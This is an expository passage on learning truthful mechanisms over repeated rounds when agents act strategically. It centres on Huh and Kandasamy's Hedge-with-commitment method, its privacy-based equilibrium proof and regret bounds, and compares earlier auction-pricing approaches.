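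The protection also depends on what observers know. Someone who knows how the other 10,000 people voted can subtract those votes from the tally to find the last person's vote. Noise in the mechanism itself would still protect that voter.

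## Planners who learn from the same agents over many rounds

The lottery makes honesty an agent's best choice when the planner decides once. If the planner meets the same agents again and uses their earlier reports to choose later mechanisms, an agent can gain from lying over the whole series even if the rule is truthful in each round.

*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) gives the example of a seller who offers a fresh copy of a good every day. She sets a price, a bidder arrives, and he buys at that price if his bid is at least as high. If he cares only about that day, he can do no better than bid his value. Suppose she charges 0.5 on the first day and then, each day, the price that would have earned the most from the earlier bids. If the first bidder's value is 0.4, he does not want to buy at 0.5. Bidding 0.4 makes the next price 0.4,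 while bidding 0.05 makes it 0.05, and he loses nothing that day. If his value is 0.9, he can bid exactly 0.5, which still gets him the good and keeps the next price at 0.5 instead of 0.9. If bidders expect to come back, the price may end up close to 0.

Computer scientists usually judge a learning algorithm by its *regret*, the total that the best single choice would have achieved over all T rounds minus the total that the algorithm achieved. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round tends to zero. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, point out that low regret does not guarantee a seller good revenue when the buyer is strategic. A buyer who values the good at 1 but accepts only prices below 0.05 leads the algorithm to charge less than 0.05. Regret is low because, given her decisions, no higher price would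 have earned more. They therefore define *strategic regret* as the revenue that the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer, minus the seller's actual revenue.

### Why the planner needs agents to discount the future or leave

A seller cannot learn profitably from a single buyer who is present in every round and cares about the future as much as the present. Huh and Kandasamy prove a version of this in the revised text of their paper. If a seller posts a possibly random price in each of T rounds and makes honesty an equilibrium, her regret is at least T/4 for some sequence of values.

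To see why, suppose the buyer's value is either 0.5 in every round or 1 in every round. A buyer with value 1 could act in every round as if the value were 0.5, so the series works like one truthful sale. The earlier argument about a single item then applies, and for one of the two values the seller loses an average of at least 0.25 per round.

A seller who tosses a coin between prices of 0.5 and 1 in every round loses 0.25 per round in expectation, whether the buyer values the good at 0.5 or 1. In this worst case, she gains nothing by remembering what the buyer did before. Amin and colleagues prove a lower bound on strategic regret for every pricing algorithm, including those that lead buyers to lie. The bound is one twelfth of the sum of the weights that the buyer gives to the rounds, which is T/12 over T rounds if the buyer does not discount the future.

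A planner can therefore hope to learn only if agents discount the future or take part in a small share of the rounds. Huh and Kandasamy combine the two conditions in one measure, α. Let wᵢ(t) be the weight that agent i gives to her utility in round t, which never rises over time. Seen from round t, everything still to come, including round t itself, is worth at most

(wᵢ(t) + wᵢ(t+1) + … + wᵢ(T)) / wᵢ(t)

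rounds like the present one. Take the smaller of this number and the number of rounds in which she appears. The far-sightedness α is the largest value of this quantity over all agents and rounds. For an agent who gives each round 10 per cent less weight than the one before, it is at most 10. For one who does not discount but appears in only 50 rounds, it is at most 50.

### Hedge and the commitment mechanism

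Huh and Kandasamy's planner starts with a finite class Π of mechanisms that are each truthful in a single round, such as a list of possible posted prices. Agents' types may change in any way from round to round. The objective may change too, and the planner may learn it only after the round ends. In each round the planner announces a lottery that runs a commitment mechanism with probability λ and otherwise runs a mechanism from Π selected using a learning algorithm called Hedge.

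Hedge gives each mechanism π in Π the weight

e^(η · (total F that π would have achieved in the earlier rounds)),

where the planner calculates F from the agents' reports, and draws a mechanism with probability proportional to its weight. The number η > 0 is the learning rate. This is the formula of the exponential mechanism, with past rounds in the role of agents. For example, suppose η = 0.01 and a price of 1 would have earned 0.1 more per round than a price of 0.5. The odds in favour of the higher price are about 2.7 to 1 after 1,000 rounds and about 22,000 to 1 after 10,000.

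F lies between −1 and 1 here, so changing one round's reports changes a mechanism's total by at most 2. By the earlier argument for the exponential mechanism, the probability of choosing any given mechanism then changes by a factor of at most e^(4η), so each round's choice is 4η-differentially private. Huh and Kandasamy call a sequence of choices *weakly* private if each choice is differentially private on its own. The usual definition is stricter because it limits what all the choices reveal together. With η = 0.001, each choice is 0.004-differentially private, but adding up these parameters over 10,000 rounds gives 40, which is too weak a guarantee to offer meaningful protection.

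The planner also needs to know how strongly the commitment mechanism penalizes lies. The *penalty gap* β is the smallest average loss an agent can suffer from misreporting in one run of that mechanism, whatever the others report. For Nissim and colleagues' commitment mechanism, β is at least p̃γ when reactions are private.

### Why honesty is an equilibrium

Suppose that each round's choice from Π is η-differentially private, with η at most 1, and that

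λβ/4η ≥ α.

Huh and Kandasamy prove that each agent's best strategy is then to be honest in every round, provided that the others are always honest. Hedge with learning rate η has a privacy parameter of 4η, so the condition becomes λβ/16η ≥ α.

The proof removes an agent's lies one at a time, starting with the last. The other agents report their types honestly whatever has happened before, so her lies can influence only the planner's choices. The planner draws each choice at random based on the earlier reports, not the earlier draws, so the agent gains nothing by waiting to see outcomes before deciding how to lie. We can therefore treat her plan as a fixed list of reports.

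If she replaces her last lie, in round t, with the truth, her expected gain in that round is at least λβ. When the planner runs a mechanism from Π, she does at least as well as she would by lying, because every mechanism in Π is truthful in a single round. When the planner runs the commitment mechanism, she avoids an average loss of at least β.

She was already going to be honest in the later rounds, and the commitment mechanism ignores history, so the change affects her there only through the choices from Π. Her utility lies between −1 and 1, and privacy limits her expected loss in each later round to 2(e^η − 1), which is at most 4η. Since the later rounds together count at most α times as much as round t, she loses at most 4ηα in total. The condition ensures that λβ is at least as large, so telling the truth in round t does not hurt her. Each such step removes one lie, so repeating it produces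 an honest plan at least as good as her original one.

Weak privacy is enough because each step of the argument changes only one report and the agent's total utility is a sum over rounds. Correlation between the outcomes of different rounds therefore doesn't matter to her. The argument holds even if everyone can see all past reports and outcomes.

However, the result is an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy. If other agents respond to what they see, one agent's lie can lead to a series of changes in their reports, and the bound no longer holds. The model also fixes the rounds in which each agent appears, so it doesn't cover a high-value buyer who skips a day to keep her value out of the seller's records. She escapes the punishment, much like the silent buyers in the one-round model.

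### What the planner loses

If agents are honest, the standard bound for Hedge and the cost of the commitment mechanism limit the regret to

4ηT + ln|Π|/η + 2λT.

Huh and Kandasamy set λ = 16ηα/β, the smallest value that the condition allows, and η = 1/√(αT) once T is large enough. The regret is then of order

(log|Π| + 1/β) · √(αT).

If α grows as T^h, this is of order T^((1+h)/2), which grows more slowly than T when h is below 1. The planner can improve the bound by instead choosing η to minimise the sum, which gives a regret of order √(αT·log|Π|/β) with the same λ.

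The regret bound depends on the number of mechanisms only through its logarithm, so the planner can learn many settings at once. In one of Huh and Kandasamy's examples, a government sells permits to n firms, sets a separate minimum price for each firm, and finds out only later how much the winners pollute. With prices in steps of 1/m, there are (m + 1)ⁿ combinations, but the regret is of order (n·log m + m²)·T^((1+h)/2).

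Their example without money is a city that sends out k mobile clinics every day, with k at least 2, to any of the m + 1 evenly spaced points on a street. Π contains all (m + 1)^k placements, and residents may use any clinic. The placement for a given day depends only on earlier reports, so nobody can gain that day by lying. As the commitment mechanism, the city uses the earlier one that builds on two neighbouring points, for which β is at least 1/m². The regret is of order

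(k·log m + m²) · T^((1+h)/2).

The constants are large. With two clinics, m = 10, α = 10, and Huh and Kandasamy's choice of η and λ, the city runs the commitment mechanism every day unless T is at least 256α/β², which is 25.6 million days, or about 70,000 years.

We can do much better in this example by using the size of the population, which their general bound ignores. F is an average over n residents, so one resident's report on one day changes each placement's total by at most 1/n, and each probability by a factor of at most e^(2η/n). Utilities lie between 0 and 1 here, so a lie gains her at most 2ηα/n over all later days, and the city can set λ = 2ηα/(nβ). For an F between 0 and 1, the standard bound for Hedge is ηT/8 + ln|Π|/η, so the regret is at most

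ηT/8 + ln|Π|/η + λT.

With 10,000 residents and ten years of daily decisions, the best η is about 0.064. The city then runs the commitment mechanism on about 1.3 per cent of days, and its average loss is at most 4.1 per cent of the street's length.

The city could also run the one-round lottery every day without using old reports. Lies would have no later effect, so honesty would remain an equilibrium however far-sighted the residents were. But the sharper bound on that lottery's loss is 0.62 for 10,000 residents, which is too large to be useful, and 0.062 for a million. Learning helps a small town because it pools reports from many days. The daily lottery works better in a large city where the best sites keep changing, since Hedge's regret is measured only against the best fixed placement.

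Huh and Kandasamy also describe a commitment mechanism that does not restrict how agents react. A manager shares k processors among n users, and each user needs a certain number to finish her job. The mechanism picks a user at random and draws a whole number r between 1 and 2k. If r is greater than her request, she gets what she asked for, and otherwise she gets nothing. The other users receive equal shares regardless of their own requests. Suppose k is 4 and the chosen user needs two processors. She gets them with probability 6/8 if she is honest and 5/8 if she asks for three, and asking for one never gives her enough. The penalty gap is at least 1/(2nk). It shrinks as the number of users grows, as it does when a planner lets one randomly chosen agent decide.

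### Earlier methods for auctions

Before this general method, researchers had worked out how to learn prices from strategic buyers. Amin and colleagues consider a single buyer who discounts the future. If her value never changes, the seller can start at a price of 1, lower it by a small percentage each time she refuses, and keep it the same each time she buys. Refusing delays her purchases and lowers the price only slightly, so an impatient buyer soon buys once the price is below her value. Suppose there are a million rounds, the buyer's value is 0.5, and she gives each round 10 per cent less weight than the one before. The seller cuts the price by about 0.1 per cent after each refusal and loses at most about 4 per cent of the greatest possible revenue. The price never falls more than about 1 per cent below the buyer's value.

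If the buyer's value is a fresh draw from a fixed distribution in each round, the seller can work in phases that double in length. In each phase she tries every price several times, then charges the most successful one until the phase ends. She discards what she has learned before the next phase, so the buyer has no reason to lie once the trials are over. To mislead her during the trials, the buyer must refuse good offers or accept bad ones, and longer trials increase the buyer's loss from doing so.

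Huang and colleagues allow different bidders on different days, with any sequence of values. They aim to keep bids close to values rather than exactly equal to them. With a small probability a, the seller draws the price at random from a grid with steps of a. A bid more than 2a away from the bidder's value then costs him at least a³/2 on that day, because the random price may fall between the two. The seller also adds noise to her running totals of what each price would have earned, which limits how much a false bid can gain him later.

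Bidders who are only roughly honest may react to prices. A low bid today can change tomorrow's price, which can change another bidder's bid, and so on, until the histories with and without the low bid differ in many bids instead of one. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that bidders see only the rounds in which they take part, and make the stored totals themselves private. Today's bid then affects later events, including other bidders' reactions, only through those private totals. Huh and Kandasamy avoid this problem because exactly honest agents do not react to anything.

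To keep the noise small, the seller stores noisy totals for blocks of rounds. The total for 14 rounds, for instance, combines the blocks 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. Each bid enters only a few blocks, so a moderate amount of noise hides it. If several bidders compete in the same round, the auction's result could also reveal their bids to one another. The seller limits this by using Hsu and colleagues' jointly private auction.

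The table shows how fast the seller's total loss grows if far-sightedness grows as T^h, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Setting | What agents do | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | One buyer, fixed value | Respond as they like | T^(1/2+h) |
| Amin and colleagues | One buyer, value drawn afresh each round | Respond as they like | T^(√h) |
| Huang and colleagues | Changing bidders, any values | Bid close to their values | T^((3+h)/4) |
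| Huh and Kandasamy | Any class of truthful one-round mechanisms | Report honestly | T^((1+h)/2) |

Huh and Kandasamy warn that such rates are not directly comparable because the settings and guarantees differ. They add that Huang and colleagues' analysis would give the same rate as theirs if bidders had discrete values. Huh and Kandasamy's method, like the one-round lottery, needs discrete types.

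In *Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees*, by Abernethy, Cummings and colleagues, the seller uses noisy, differentially private counts of past bids to estimate the whole distribution of values in each of several groups of bidders. The seller then runs the auction that Roger Myerson proved maximises revenue when the distributions are known. If nobody takes part in more than ten rounds, values go up to £100 and ε is 0.0001, a bidder can gain at most about 20p in total by lying. Average revenue approaches the optimum as the number of rounds grows.

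In another version, Abernethy and colleagues run a strictly truthful "punishing mechanism" with small probability, so that in an exact equilibrium everyone bids close to her value. This also requires each round's allocation and payments to be private, and assumes that the distribution of bids changes little from one round to the next. A constant loss remains however long the seller learns.

### Newer problems

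Recent papers mostly study more specific problems than Huh and Kandasamy do. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025) considers sellers who can use information about each sale to set its price. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) studies forecasters who might distort today's prediction to gain influence later. It makes exactly truthful reporting optimal for forecasters who regard the events as independent of one another's reports.

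Huh and Kandasamy assume that every mechanism in Π is already truthful in a single round, which leaves out problems where the planner must first learn how to make agents honest. A seller can safely test reserve prices in a second-price auction because that auction is truthful whatever she knows. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) points out that such experiments are not safe in general. A poorly chosen mechanism can immediately lead agents to lie or make little effort, which spoils the data the planner is learning from.

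Agents who learn can be exploited too. In *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026), bidders use low-regret algorithms to decide how to bid, and the auctioneer may change the auction's rules in every round. The paper gives learning algorithms for the bidders that limit how much revenue the auctioneer can extract by changing the rules.
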